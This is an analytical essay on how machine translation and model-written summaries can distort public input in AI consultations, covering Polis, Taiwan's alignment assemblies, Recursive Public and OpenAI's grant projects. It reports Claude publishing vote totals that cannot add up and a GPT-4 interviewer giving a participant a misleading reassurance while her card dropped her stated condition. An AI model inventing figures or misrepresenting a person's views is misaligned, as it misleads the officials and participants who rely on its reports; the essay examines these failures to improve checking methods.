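Arka Dhar, who joined the conversation with Tang for OpenAI, had noticed while trying Polis that nearly everyone agrees with generic statements, while details divide people. Tang replied that general statements are useful in the first week, as proof that agreement is possible, and that participants return in the second week with more detailed variations. Dhar's observation makes the direction of a translation error partly predictable, because a translator who drops a contentious detail makes the statement more generic, which will tend to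 raise its support.

The other reply, also from Tang's second week, is that voters who dislike a statement's wording can submit a better one. There are signs that this kind of correction happens. Gelauff found that when organizers added statements to a running conversation, 9.8% closely resembled an earlier statement by a participant, compared with 0.2% that resembled a later one. Many of the 9.8% are probably corrected versions of the earlier statements. Polis also helps new wordings get seen, because its formula for choosing which statement to show next strongly favours those with few votes.

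A mistranslation is harder to repair this way than a clumsy sentence, because people who read it usually don't know that anything is wrong and just vote against a statement they disagree with. Only about 16% of participants submit a statement, and only about 8.5% are known to return for a second session, so most of those who voted on the bad version will never see a better one. If a reader of the translation submits the new wording, the same software has to translate it back for everyone else.

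The remedy also depends on the moderator. Roughly half of the 119 conversations allowed voting on new statements only after approval, and organizers rejected about 45% of all submitted statements. Participants aren't told why a statement was rejected. A moderator who reads only Mandarin might well mistake an improved English wording for a duplicate and reject it.

The best time to check a translation is still during approval, before anyone has voted, because replacing a statement then loses no votes. Two bilingual volunteers could read each new statement in both languages and ask its author for a clearer wording if the translation fails. This would delay voting on the statement, and because most participants come only once, most of those who arrive while it is waiting for approval will never vote on it.

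## Model-written summaries in Taiwan's alignment assemblies and the Recursive Public project

Polis ranks statements by their votes, but few ministers will read a ranking of more than a hundred statements, so someone has to summarize it. Day-long discussions, whether in person or by video, also need summarizing. In Taiwan's alignment assemblies, facilitators and officials summarized the discussions themselves, while a language model produced a separate report on the Polis comments. Recursive Public, one of OpenAI's ten grant projects, relied more on models and checked their output against human summaries.

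### Sticky notes in Taipei and Tainan

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) followed the Polis conversation of July 2023 with workshops in Taipei in August and Tainan in September. According to moda's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, 95 people took part. Most had entered the ministry's competition for visions of life with AI, and the organizers, a team from National Chengchi University, invited experts to join them. About 40% were between 18 and 29, and over 60% worked in digital technology or design. The organizers acknowledged that designers were overrepresented.

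The team sorted the opinions from Polis into six themes, including data openness and intellectual property, and set up a table for each. Each table seated six people from the relevant communities, two experts and two facilitators. The facilitators typically used sticky notes to record keywords from what people said, and at the end they organized the opinions into suggestions. They had rehearsed this.

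A few keywords leave little room for conditions, though everyone at the table could see the notes and object. The ministry's account also preserves some minority views. For example, it reports that most groups thought traceable data necessary but a few did not.

The participants presumably spoke Mandarin. If so, the facilitators would have summarized in Mandarin, and the English translation would have come last. A translation error would then mislead foreign readers but not the Taiwanese officials. The English account probably contains such an error. It gives 126 as the average number of arguments each Polis voter proposed, which would mean more than 50,000 arguments from 403 voters. Almost certainly, 126 was the total, since the statements the account quotes are numbered no higher than 118.

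According to Tang, the Polis conversation and the workshops together produced a "constitutional" document, a set of written principles for training the Taiwanese language model TAIDE. A view left off the sticky notes would therefore have had little chance of influencing the model.

### The online assembly of March 2024

On March 23, 2024, 450 people met online to discuss how AI could help protect information integrity. moda lists Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, a university institute and the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) among the organizers. The ministry had texted a survey to 200,000 people and drawn a stratified random sample from those willing to take part, so that the group would resemble the population in traits such as gender, residence and occupation.

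The announcement calls all 450 "everyday citizens". In moda's *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang says they included 120 practitioners, more than a quarter. If the organizers recruited the practitioners separately, only the other 330 or so could be a cross-section of the public.

Participants talked in groups of ten on the Stanford platform, which transcribes each room live. The ministry doesn't name the language in any of its accounts, but it was presumably Mandarin. In May 2024, staff from the ministry and ITRI presented the assembly to British officials and their consultants. Tang told them that participants who saw a mistake in the transcript or the automatic summary could interrupt and correct it. The platform's developers describe subtitles but no summaries, so Tang may have meant only the transcript. This is a useful safeguard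 because the speaker is still in the room. But the mistake stays in the transcript along with the spoken correction, so whoever analyses it later has to notice that the correction replaces the mistake.

A visitor asked whether people had been sceptical of analysis by AI. Tang replied that Talk to the City, the summarizing tool added to Polis in 2023, was still experimental. The officials who drafted Taiwan's anti-fraud bill had not used it and had read the output of the Stanford platform themselves. Earlier, Tang had said the tool could automatically find clusters of opinion in an entire transcript, a job that used to take senior researchers a month. Tang expected to test newer models side by side with human summarizers. Nobody in the conversation gave an error rate for the transcripts or mentioned a second person checking the officials' reading.

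Officials therefore most likely summarized the Mandarin discussion in Mandarin before the summary was translated into English. The two English versions of the three main conclusions differ.

| Subject | moda's written announcement | Tang's account to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| The public's role | People should help formulate AI rules, with penalties and enforcement | The government should keep inviting people to help make policy and standards |
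| Content | Platforms should analyse and distinguish "controversial information" and content that is hard to discern | Platforms should identify deceptive uses of AI that are hard for humans to discern |
| Platforms | They should manage and identify information and keep it secure | Someone should evaluate how well they do this and whether they follow good cybersecurity practice |

"Controversial" means something very different from "deceptive". A platform that has to single out controversial information must judge opinions, which many people who dislike deepfakes would oppose. Perhaps a translator chose a poor word, or perhaps Tang narrowed the conclusion for an audience of technology companies. The Mandarin text would show which happened. Tang also did not mention the penalties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which might have had to pay them, although the companies had already received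 the full results in writing.

The record of that meeting has transcription errors of its own. Tang is quoted as saying that the survey went out through the official "Baldwin one SMS platform", apparently a mishearing of 111, the government's text message number. A little later, the transcript reads that platforms must "identify the session", where the context calls for "deception". Tang had told the speakers that they could edit the transcript for 14 days, which is also a sensible safeguard, but it depends on busy people rereading what they said.

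### How Talk to the City works

The AI Objectives Institute, a research organization in the United States and Britain, develops Talk to the City as open-source software. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, explain how the 2023 version differed from Polis. Polis looks only at votes and groups people, while Talk to the City reads the comments and groups ideas. It works in four steps:

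1. A language model reads each comment and writes out the arguments in it.
2. Software converts each argument into an embedding and puts arguments with similar embeddings into the same cluster.
3. A language model writes a label and a summary for each cluster.
4. The finished report displays comments that belong to each cluster, so that readers can see what lies behind the summary.

By the following year, the order of the steps had changed. *How can AI be used to inform policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) describes a process in which the model first reads all the contributions and lists topics and subtopics. It then extracts claims from each contribution, assigns them to those topics and merges equivalent claims. This order produces tidier reports, but a view that fits none of the topics may be left out.

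Merging similar statements can lose a condition in either language. The model may treat "AI may draft official letters" and "AI may draft official letters if a civil servant checks them" as equivalent because their wording is so close. If the merged statement omits the check, the people who insisted on it will be counted as supporters of the unconditional version.

The ministry applied the tool to the 126 statements from the Polis conversation of July 2023. The English report that the ministry hosts groups 151 arguments into four clusters: adapting to AI (61), law and ethics (31), AI as a tool and collaborator (31), and creative work (28). There are more arguments than statements because GPT-4, which extracted the arguments, could split a statement in two.

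In the ministry's account of the workshops, 94% of 155 voters agreed with statement 44, that the line between human and machine creations is becoming blurred and that intellectual property and legal liability need a thorough look. The Talk to the City report appears to put the first half of the statement in its cluster on adapting to AI and the second half in its cluster on law. Nobody voted on the halves separately, so the 94% may not hold for each. Someone could have agreed with the whole statement because of the legal part while thinking the first part exaggerated.

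The two English texts also translate the statement differently. The ministry's account has AI technology that "advances toward new boundaries", while the Talk to the City report has it developing "at an unprecedented speed". They probably can't both be faithful to the same Mandarin words. The two versions of statement 48 differ less. In one, AI *standards must* consider cultures worldwide and not just the views of a *single* country. In the other, *regulations should* do so and not just follow *specific* countries. A standard may be voluntary, while a regulation usually isn't, and "should" is weaker than "must".

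These pairs only partly show whether the Chinese and English reports agree. The AI Objectives Institute's page *Talk to the City* says the report is available in English or Mandarin, but it doesn't explain whether the model summarized the comments separately in each language or someone translated a finished report. Separate summaries could contain different arguments, while a translation would carry over the original summary's arguments along with any mistakes. Readers of the English report can open the prompt GPT-4 received for the extraction, which is a good place to look for the answer.

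The cluster summaries also make it unclear how many people held a view. According to the summary on law and ethics, "the participants" called for strict regulation, including a real-name system for internet users. This could come from a single statement, and the summary doesn't give the votes on that statement.

The tool also processed recorded speech. Turan and McKenzie report that it was used on transcripts from Taiwan's AI Assembly in late 2023 and identified topics that were not in the workshops' formal programme. These were probably not the ministry's own workshops, as Taiwan's AI Academy was planning a separate series for November and December. A note by g0v links to a version of the resulting report with "translations" in its name. Part of the material was evidently translated, but it is unclear from the name whether this happened before or after the model extracted its claims.

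### Recursive Public

Recursive Public was a joint project of vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute. "Recursive" refers to the plan to feed the results of each discussion into the next. The team recruited through newsletters, social media and personal contacts, with no recruitment budget. The international participants came from 52 countries, but 52% were from Britain, about 65% were men, and about half worked in or around AI.

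| Group | Participants | Subject on Polis | Statements | Who or what summarized them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | 528 | Priorities for governing AI | 389 | Talk to the City, with an analyst describing the clusters |
| Youth, international | 327 | Whether AI should adapt to local culture and law | 51 or 59 (accounts differ) | Claude, a model made by Anthropic, and analysts |
| Taiwan | 212 | The same | 75 | Analysts |

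About 40 people from the Taiwanese group also met in person. These groups total 1,067 people, though Devine and colleagues elsewhere say that "700+" took part in the digital consultations.

Devine and colleagues list translation among the uses of AI they did not try. In moda's *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, recorded in late 2023, Hou asked whether the Talk to the City report for OpenAI came from Chinese data or from a translation. Cui, who worked on the project for vTaiwan, replied that the data came from the international track and was in English. So the model summarized English comments in English, and participants from 52 countries had to take part in that language.

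Hou then said she had found a version of the report in traditional Chinese. Cui didn't know where it came from and said too many versions were circulating. Hou suggested that the groups agree on a format for recording how they produced each test report. A date, the language of the data and the translator's name would have been enough to answer her question.

English readers received the Taiwanese discussion as a human-written summary. It says, for example, that most people at the meeting wanted users to be able to switch the output, and that whether AI models should localize it was "heavily debated". Devine and colleagues do not say who put this into English or how many people "most" refers to.

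For the international group, the team gave Talk to the City only statements that had more than five votes and the same answer from at least 75% of voters. This filter removed 139 of the 389 statements before the tool mapped the opinions. It is a reasonable way to look for consensus, but the resulting map is not a summary of what people said. Devine and colleagues describe geopolitics and international governance as notably more divisive than digital rights. They apparently based this on how many of the remaining statements reached 90% consensus, so the comparison left out the most disputed statements.

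The analyst improved on the model's labels for at least two clusters. Talk to the City had labelled one cluster "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and another "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation". One was mainly about the damage AI does to the environment and the other about using AI to protect it, so the team renamed them "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism". Devine and colleagues warn that another analyst might legitimately have interpreted the clusters differently.

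### Totals that cannot be right

The youth group's results went to Claude, which sorted them into three themes and gave totals for each.

| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 |
| AI needs careful regulation | 12 | 186 | 13 |

The themes contain 54 statements, the number that had drawn at least ten votes, and have 925 votes in total. But the four statements that the same summary quotes with individual results drew 919 of those votes. That leaves six votes for the other 50 statements, which should have at least 500 at ten or more each.

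The totals are not averages per statement either, because 281 and 86 add up to 367 and only 327 people took part. They also don't count the people who disagreed with at least one statement in each theme. 207 people disagreed with the statement on whether ChatGPT should answer questions about women's rights differently in different countries, about twice the highest disagreement total for any theme. Most likely the model wrote down plausible numbers without adding anything up, which language models are prone to do with long tables.

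Claude also ranked universal principles as the theme with the most consensus, although its own figures showed 77% agreement for that theme and 93% for careful regulation. It may have been comparing only the two opposing positions.

The team also had analysts summarize the discussions, partly as a check on the models. Devine and colleagues report "strong alignment" between the human summaries and Claude's but give no figure. This is plausible for the broad picture, since both describe a divided group. But the check did not keep the totals out of the published report. Two summaries can both describe split opinion while one has the numbers wrong, so somebody has to check the numbers against the data separately.

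### What links to the original words can catch

Traceability means that each claim in a summary links to the original words that support it. Its main use is to help readers catch made-up claims. If a summary includes the claim that participants called for a ban on AI in schools, but the link leads to a comment about homework, the reader can see that the comment doesn't support the claim.

In a small example from Recursive Public, Devine and colleagues quote a statement under the heading "Pragmatism and action in democratisation". It says there should be less discussion of how to *moralise* AI, and 42 people supported it while 4 opposed it. The statement doesn't mention democracy, so perhaps the participant mistyped "democratise", or perhaps whoever wrote the heading misread the statement. People outside the team can notice this mismatch only because Devine and colleagues quoted the statement.

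Readers cannot find omitted views by tracing a summary's claims to their sources, because the links start only from claims the summary makes. A reader could check every link, find them all correct and still not learn that the summary had ignored a third of the participants.

Checking a summary against its linked quotation also fails when the quotation is a translation. The quotations in moda's English Talk to the City report are translated, presumably from Mandarin in most cases. If a translation reverses a comment's meaning, a summary based on it will match the quotation and still be wrong, just as it would with a faulty transcript. This is easy to fix because Polis keeps the typed text. A report can print the Mandarin statement and its number next to the English so that any bilingual reader can check the translation.

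Turan and McKenzie recommend linking summaries to their sources, letting participants write their own brief analysis to compare with the model's, and asking participants whether a summary represents their views. Asking participants could expose omissions that links miss, if the people asked include those whose views were left out. Devine and colleagues also advise asking participants to check summaries for accuracy. Turan and McKenzie warn that a model may soften opinions that participants expressed harshly, because developers train models to avoid giving offence.

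Tang thought some departure from people's words could be useful. In the conversation with Turan, Hou and Cui, Turan said that people might tell a chatbot meant to represent them, "I would never say this." Tang replied that they might also say the term was wrong, and argued that a paraphrase the original speaker can barely accept may be what lets an opposing group understand the idea. Tang thought that building bridges between groups necessarily involves some misrepresentation. This is a good argument for using models to draft compromise statements that people can then vote on, but a poor one for attributing those compromises to people who said something else. A published summary should make clear whether it is proposing a compromise or reporting what people said.

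### Measuring support and coverage

Two measurements would show most of what can go wrong in a summary. The first is support, the share of its claims that the source backs up. The second is coverage, the share of the participants' distinct views that the summary keeps, with a separate figure for each language:

support = supported claims / all claims in the summary

coverage in a language = views kept from that language / distinct views expressed in that language

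Suppose a consultation receives 60 comments in Mandarin and 40 in English. The comments in each language contain 10 distinct views, with no overlap between the two. A model writes an English summary that keeps 5 of the Mandarin views and 9 of the English ones.

| | Mandarin | English | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Distinct views | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Views in the summary | 5 | 9 | 14 |
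| Support | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage | 50% | 90% | 70% |

The summary omits half the Mandarin views, even though every claim in it is true to its source and a reader who follows the links will find nothing wrong. Mandarin speakers wrote 60% of the comments but supplied only 5 of the 14 claims (36%). Each language needs its own coverage figure because the combined figure of 70% looks tolerable and doesn't show this gap.

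The published evaluation of Talk to the City comes close to measuring whether the source interviews support the tool's claims. AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) reports a review of 529 claims that the tool extracted from interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. The institute's team flagged 26 claims (4.91%) as inaccurate or in the wrong category, or removed them. After corrections, the removed claims came to 15 (2.84%). These results are fairly encouraging, but the same document says that in reports so far, up to 10% of the extracted opinions repeated others or were in the wrong category.

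However, both percentages are shares of the claims the model extracted, so the error rate could have been the same even if the model had overlooked half of what the interviewees said. The evaluation also covered only one set of American interviews, so Taiwanese officials can learn little from it about how well the model handles Mandarin comments.

Coverage is harder to measure because someone first has to list the views in the comments. Two people who read the original language should do this independently, before they see the model's summary, and they need a rule for deciding when two comments express the same view. A strict rule would require the comments to take the same side and attach the same conditions. Under that rule, if the summary leaves out a view's condition, the view counts as lost.

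Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many views both readers missed. Suppose one reader finds 8 views and the other finds 6, with 4 on both lists, so together they have found 10. The second reader found half of the first reader's views. If her 6 views are also half of all the views, the total is 12 (8 × 6 / 4), and both readers missed about 2. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because a view that is obscure to one reader tends to be obscure to the other.

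The figures in the example are enough to criticize that summary, but not to conclude that the model is worse at Mandarin. If the model treated both languages alike and dropped 6 of the 20 views at random, a gap this large would still occur about one time in seven. Mandarin speakers might also have expressed subtler views that are harder to summarize in any language. To separate these explanations, a researcher could have professional translators put all 100 comments into both languages, run the model several times on each version and compare how well the summaries cover the same views.

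The basic check would be quick for a consultation the size of Taiwan's in 2023. Two people could read the 126 short statements in an afternoon, then look for each view in the English report.

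## Asking participants to approve what a model wrote: the other OpenAI grant projects

In Recursive Public, analysts compared a model's summaries with their own. It can be simpler to show participants what the model wrote and ask them whether it is right. Of the eight OpenAI grant projects other than Recursive Public and Rappler's, three asked people to judge model-written accounts of public opinion. Of these, only Democratic Fine-Tuning relied mainly on the judgment of the people whose views the text was supposed to express.

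### Languages and model-written text in the eight projects

Democratic Fine-Tuning, Collective Dialogues and Generative Social Choice each worked in one language, recruited only in the United States, and published their questions and answers in English. Their results are still useful here because a model rewrote what participants had said, and rewriting can drop a condition that a participant set as easily as translation can.

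| Project | Language of participation | Translation | What a model wrote | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | English | None apparent | Cards describing each person's values | The participant |
| Collective Dialogues | English | None apparent | Draft policy clauses | Facilitators and experts, then voters |
| Generative Social Choice | English | None apparent | Five statements of opinion | A new sample of 100 people |
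| Case Law for AI Policy | Not given | Not given | New versions of test cases | Participants, who could edit them |
| Deliberation at Scale | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Aligned | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Inclusive.AI | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Ubuntu-AI | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

"Not given" means that OpenAI's account of the lessons from the program doesn't mention the detail. The team's own report may well include it.

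Of the last five projects, Ubuntu-AI is the most likely to have needed translation. African artists supply pictures of their work with written descriptions, and AI developers pay to use them. According to a speaker at OpenAI's Demo Day, the team reaches artists through non-governmental organizations. Someone at one of these organizations could easily translate an artist's description, and the artist would be the best person to check the translation.

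Inclusive.AI tested voting methods that might give underserved groups more influence. Participants spread voting tokens over several statements, and in one method the number of votes was the square root of the tokens used, so four tokens counted as two votes. The resulting numbers show how strongly people feel and need no translation, but they are reliable only if participants read an accurate version of each statement.

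Case Law for AI Policy, from the University of Washington, collects example requests to a chatbot and people's judgments of how it should respond. In OpenAI's recorded talk *Collective Alignment* (2024), team member Kevin Feng gave the example of a user comparing the Canadian Green Party's climate policy with that of three rival parties. A rule to "consider both sides" is little help when there are four parties. Participants pick a feature of a case to change, a model rewrites the case, and participants can edit the result freely. Editing is a better safeguard than a yes-or-no question because people can correct errors they find, although the text they edit in this project is a hypothetical request and not their own opinion.

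The other two projects are Aligned and Deliberation at Scale, a largely Dutch consortium that runs small video discussions led by AI. OpenAI describes Aligned as using a "community notes" algorithm, which favours proposals supported by people who usually disagree.

### Cards that describe a person's values

Democratic Fine-Tuning asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should handle difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes how GPT-4 interviewed each participant about past decisions and people they admired, then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied. Of the participants, 97% got a card, and the whole process took a median of 15 minutes.

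The Meaning Alignment Institute designed the cards to leave out part of what people said. Its *OpenAI x DFT* explains that the team wanted the reasons behind slogans such as "My Body, My Choice", since people who disagree about abortion may share those reasons. The institute reports that participants endorsed the cards as expressing what they cared about even better than their first answers did. That is a fair defence if the aim is to find shared values. But the cards often omit which side a participant took on abortion, so they are a poor record of what people wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl.

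Before showing a participant a new card, the software searched the existing cards for a close match and used a model to judge whether the two expressed the same value. If they did, the participant saw the existing card and rated how well it fitted. The 500 interviews produced 85 distinct cards, so most participants probably saw one that had first been written for someone else. When the team later asked participants about these merged cards, 95% felt well represented. Few of these exercises measured fidelity by asking the people whose views were being described.

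One published interview shows how an objection can get lost. The participant opposed abortion on religious grounds, and her card, titled "Religious Adherence", instructed ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She approved it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that her card wouldn't guide conversations with all users and asked whether she was satisfied, and she said no. It then asked whether the card was accurate for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and ended the interview. The card printed in the transcript doesn't limit the instruction to Christian users.

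She had stated the condition clearly, in the same language as the card, and repeated it when challenged. A less patient participant would have given up sooner. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the institute wanted to use the cards to train one model for people of different ideologies and cultures. Even if she had accepted the card, she would have misunderstood its purpose.

The team also combined the cards into a "moral graph" showing which values people consider wiser than others. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone moving from one value to another, and participants voted on whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive story could sway the vote. They then showed participants where their own value had ended up, and 89% thought its position was fair. In an appendix, they describe this result as people endorsing the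 winning value over their own, but participants could think the position was fair and still prefer their own value.

For comparison, the team ran two Polis conversations with 300 Americans each. Klingefjord and colleagues report that the interviewed participants gave higher ratings than the Polis participants on every relevant survey question. Some of the difference may come from the interview itself, since people may feel better represented after a chatbot asks about their lives for several minutes. The team has not yet tested the method in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

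### Policy clauses and a final vote

Collective Dialogues used model-written text to draft policies for AI assistants. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three runs, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. In each, 250 to 300 Americans first answered open questions on Remesh, a discussion platform, and voted on some of one another's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so a model predicted the missing votes. The team then ranked each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least.

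GPT-4 summarized the highest-ranked answers and drafted clauses from them. For each clause, the software looked for the answer that best supported it, and GPT-4 rated how far the clause followed from that answer, from 0 to 1. The clause's "justification score" was this rating multiplied by the lowest support the answer received from any group. In the published example, a rating of 0.8 and support of 0.6 gave a score of 0.48.

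In that example, the clause GPT-4 drafted differs from the participant's answer in ways that the rating of 0.8 doesn't show. The participant wanted the assistant to prioritize reputable medical sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional, but only if a user clearly intended to make a health decision based on vaccine information. The clause requires links to reputable sources and peer-reviewed studies whatever the user intends, and it doesn't mention consulting a professional. The links and studies may have come from other participants' answers, but this answer, which the software had picked as the best evidence, doesn't support them.

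Facilitators then read each clause next to its supporting answer and usually kept 7 to 15 out of 30 to 40, so they had a good chance to notice such changes. Experts suggested improvements next. Doctors, for instance, proposed ranking medical evidence with medical societies' guidelines first and doctors' opinions last. This probably improved the policy, but it also means the final text includes the experts' own ideas. Konya and colleagues don't report how often facilitators corrected a clause because it misrepresented an answer.

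After a second group had commented on the draft, 1,000 people voted on the final version.

| Policy | Overall support | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% |

OpenAI reported that all the policy guidelines had over 72% support in each party group. That figure is for each of the three policies as a whole, and the lowest values are exactly 72%. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. The samples were unusually enthusiastic about AI, and Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be as much as 10% lower.

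None of this measures how well the clauses matched the original answers, and neither does the finding that 79% of participants believed their contributions would be used appropriately. The share was 78% among people in the first round of discussions, who answered before GPT-4 had drafted any clauses. They had no text to check, so they were expressing trust in the process.

### Five statements for a hundred people

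*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) tried to represent the range of opinion in a population with a few statements. It asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion in detail. GPT-4o condensed each person's answers into bullet points and a short summary, and the team used these to generate five statements.

The method guarantees a form of proportional representation. Each statement represents a group of 20 people. If some other statement would represent 20 people at a given level or better, at least one of those 20 must already have a statement that represents them that well. The standard De and colleagues applied to questions for expert panels is similar, but here the other statement can be anything someone could write, including a compromise no participant thought of. The guarantee holds only if the model perfectly predicts how each person would rate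 any statement.

Fish and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could predict participants' ratings of statements. Each participant had rated how well five example statements captured their view, on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". The team hid one rating at a time and had the model predict it. The 500 predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

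This check measured the model against participants' own judgments, and the model did well. But it doesn't show that the model correctly interpreted what people wrote, because the model also had each person's ratings of the other four statements and their reasons. A participant who rated a strict ban "exceptionally" will probably rate a call for easy access "very poorly", and the model could predict that without using the longer answers. Hiding all the ratings would better test how well it interprets free text.

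To test the five final statements, the team recruited 100 new people and matched 20 to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is good evidence that the statements suit Americans in general, and better evidence than approval from the original participants, who might have liked the statements because they had helped to shape them. But it can't show whether the model was faithful to the first 100 people, because it could have misrepresented several of them and still produced statements that many other Americans agree with.

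*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up by Niclas Boehmer and two members of the original team, introduced a version called PROSE that needs only some text about each person, which makes it easier to apply to existing comments. But if the commenters never rated any statements, organizers can't test the model's predictions against actual ratings the way Fish and colleagues did.

### Would approval reveal a translation error?

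Asking participants to approve a model's text can catch errors if they compare the final text with their own words in a language they read well. For example, if a Brazilian says that chatbots may joke about religion only when asked, and a card in Portuguese leaves out "only when asked", she can spot the omission. Her approval covers only the Portuguese card, so if software then translates it into English, the translation needs its own check.

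A vote on the final text, by contrast, shows only whether people like what they read. Suppose Spanish speakers in a consultation on health chatbots agree that *los asistentes no deben guardar conversaciones sobre salud, salvo que el usuario lo pida* (assistants should not store conversations about health unless the user asks). The translation software drops the *no*, so the English version says that assistants should store the conversations unless the user asks. That sounds odd, so the model that drafts the clauses adds "them to stop" at the end. Under the resulting clause, users have to object to keep their conversations from being stored, whereas the original rule protected them by default.

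In the final vote, 800 people read English and 200 read Spanish. The new clause sounds useful and offers a choice, so 90% of the English readers support it. The rest of the vote depends on which text the Spanish speakers receive.

| Text on the Spanish ballot | Support among 800 English readers | Support among 200 Spanish readers | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faithful translation of the mistranslated English clause | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) | 80% |
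| The original Spanish sentence | 720 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 90% |

In the first case, the mistranslated clause gets 80% support, and the organizers can truthfully report that a large majority backs it. Konya and colleagues would also report support in the least favourable demographic group, a useful precaution. But their groups were based on age, gender, religion, race, education and party, so the 40% support among Spanish speakers would show up only if someone added language to the list, and even then it would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

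The second case is worse. Organizers might well put the original sentence on the Spanish ballot, since nobody has to translate it. Support rises to 90% in both languages, although the two groups have voted for opposite rules.

Asking a few of the original authors would take less work than another vote and be more likely to find the error. A human translator would put the final English clause into Spanish, and the authors would compare it with their own sentence. If five authors read it independently and each has an even chance of noticing the difference, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A single objection should be enough to make the organizers look again, so somebody has to read the comments as well as count the approvals.

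Approval rates also depend on how readily people say yes. Participants who have just finished a paid 15-minute interview may accept a card that is roughly right. Organizers could measure this by randomly giving some participants a card with a condition deliberately removed, and telling them afterwards. If 95% approved the accurate cards and 80% approved the altered ones, the 95% approval rate would be weak evidence that the accurate cards had kept participants' conditions. It would be strong evidence if only 10% approved the altered cards.

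### OpenAI's Collective Alignment team

OpenAI's Collective Alignment team took up the grant projects' ideas in 2024. In the April talk, Teddy Lee, the team's product manager, said the team was incorporating several prototypes into OpenAI's development processes and wanted to hear from people who don't use its products as well as those who do. He hoped public input would help the models suit local contexts. His example was bedtime stories, which might emphasize respect for elders more in Asia than in the United States. He also saw a business opportunity, because people are more likely to pay for a model that works well in their language.

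The published transcript of the talk shows that such input can easily go wrong even in English. In the sentence about bedtime stories, "ChatGPT" appears as "Chattopadhyay", a Bengali surname. The transcript of the 2023 Demo Day has a more serious example, in which a speaker describing the people at a meeting in Taiwan seems to list "aboriginal people, new immigrants, communists". The last word is probably a mishearing, perhaps of "columnists", and the speaker could have corrected it in seconds.

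Anyone using OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study as evidence of opinion in several countries should first check its language requirements. If everyone had to read and answer in English, the study avoided translation errors but favoured people with good English. If participants could give their reasons in other languages, they should then check whether a model processed the original text or a translation, and whether any participants saw the result.

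## Machine translation between participants in three other exercises

Stanford separated its discussion rooms by language, and several of the OpenAI projects worked only in English. In three other exercises, participants read and judged machine translations of one another's written answers. This is the most demanding use of translation, because in a live session an answer reaches voters within minutes, before anyone can check the translation.

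The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, a series of worldwide consultations on AI. In 2024 a network of peace organizations used a similar method with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The European Union's institutions opened a website in 24 languages for the Conference on the Future of Europe, a public consultation that ran from 2021 to 2022.

| | Global Dialogues | Israeli and Palestinian joint dialogue | Conference on the Future of Europe |
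|---|---|---|---|
| Languages people write in | Seven, not named | Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic, English | The EU's 24 official languages |
| Translation software | Built into the Remesh platform, engine not named | Google Translate | eTranslation, made by the European Commission |
| What other participants see | A translation into the language they chose | Versions in all three languages | A translation if they click a button |
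| Votes nobody cast | Software predicts them | Software predicts them, but a complete final vote follows | Not given |
| Language of analysis | The organizer's main language | All three | Not given |
| Human review of translated answers | Not given | None during the live dialogue; native speakers reviewed the final statements | Not given |
| Published error rate | Not given | Not given | Not given |

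These entries come from the organizers' and vendors' own accounts.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), an article for the recruitment company Prolific, gives 1,000 participants per round, which would total only 6,000 over six rounds.

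According to Banks, the project translates the questions into seven languages with software, and people then adapt the wording to each region. Before the first round, the project tested the timing, the flow of the questions and the technical connections in a pilot with 20 participants. Even if the pilot used all seven languages, it had only about three participants per language, too few to find much confusing wording.

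Banks doesn't mention any such review for the answers, which Remesh translates as they come in. According to *Multi-Language Conversations*, Remesh's current help page for organizers, each participant picks a language at the start and uses it to read and answer the questions. The platform then translates every answer into each voter's language. The moderator and the analysts see everything in one main language. Anyone who wants the original wording has to export the data to a file, which contains both the participant's text and a translation.

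Voters in this process therefore have the least chance of noticing a mistake. An analyst can compare a Turkish answer with its English version in the exported file, but the help page doesn't describe any way for voters to see the original, or for its author to see and correct the translation.

Seven languages is a small number for 70 countries. Remesh allows up to ten per conversation, and participants must choose from those the organizer has set up. Remesh's list of supported languages doesn't name Swahili, Hausa or Urdu, though it includes an unexplained "Other" entry. Many participants in Africa and South Asia presumably write in a second language before the software translates their words into a third.

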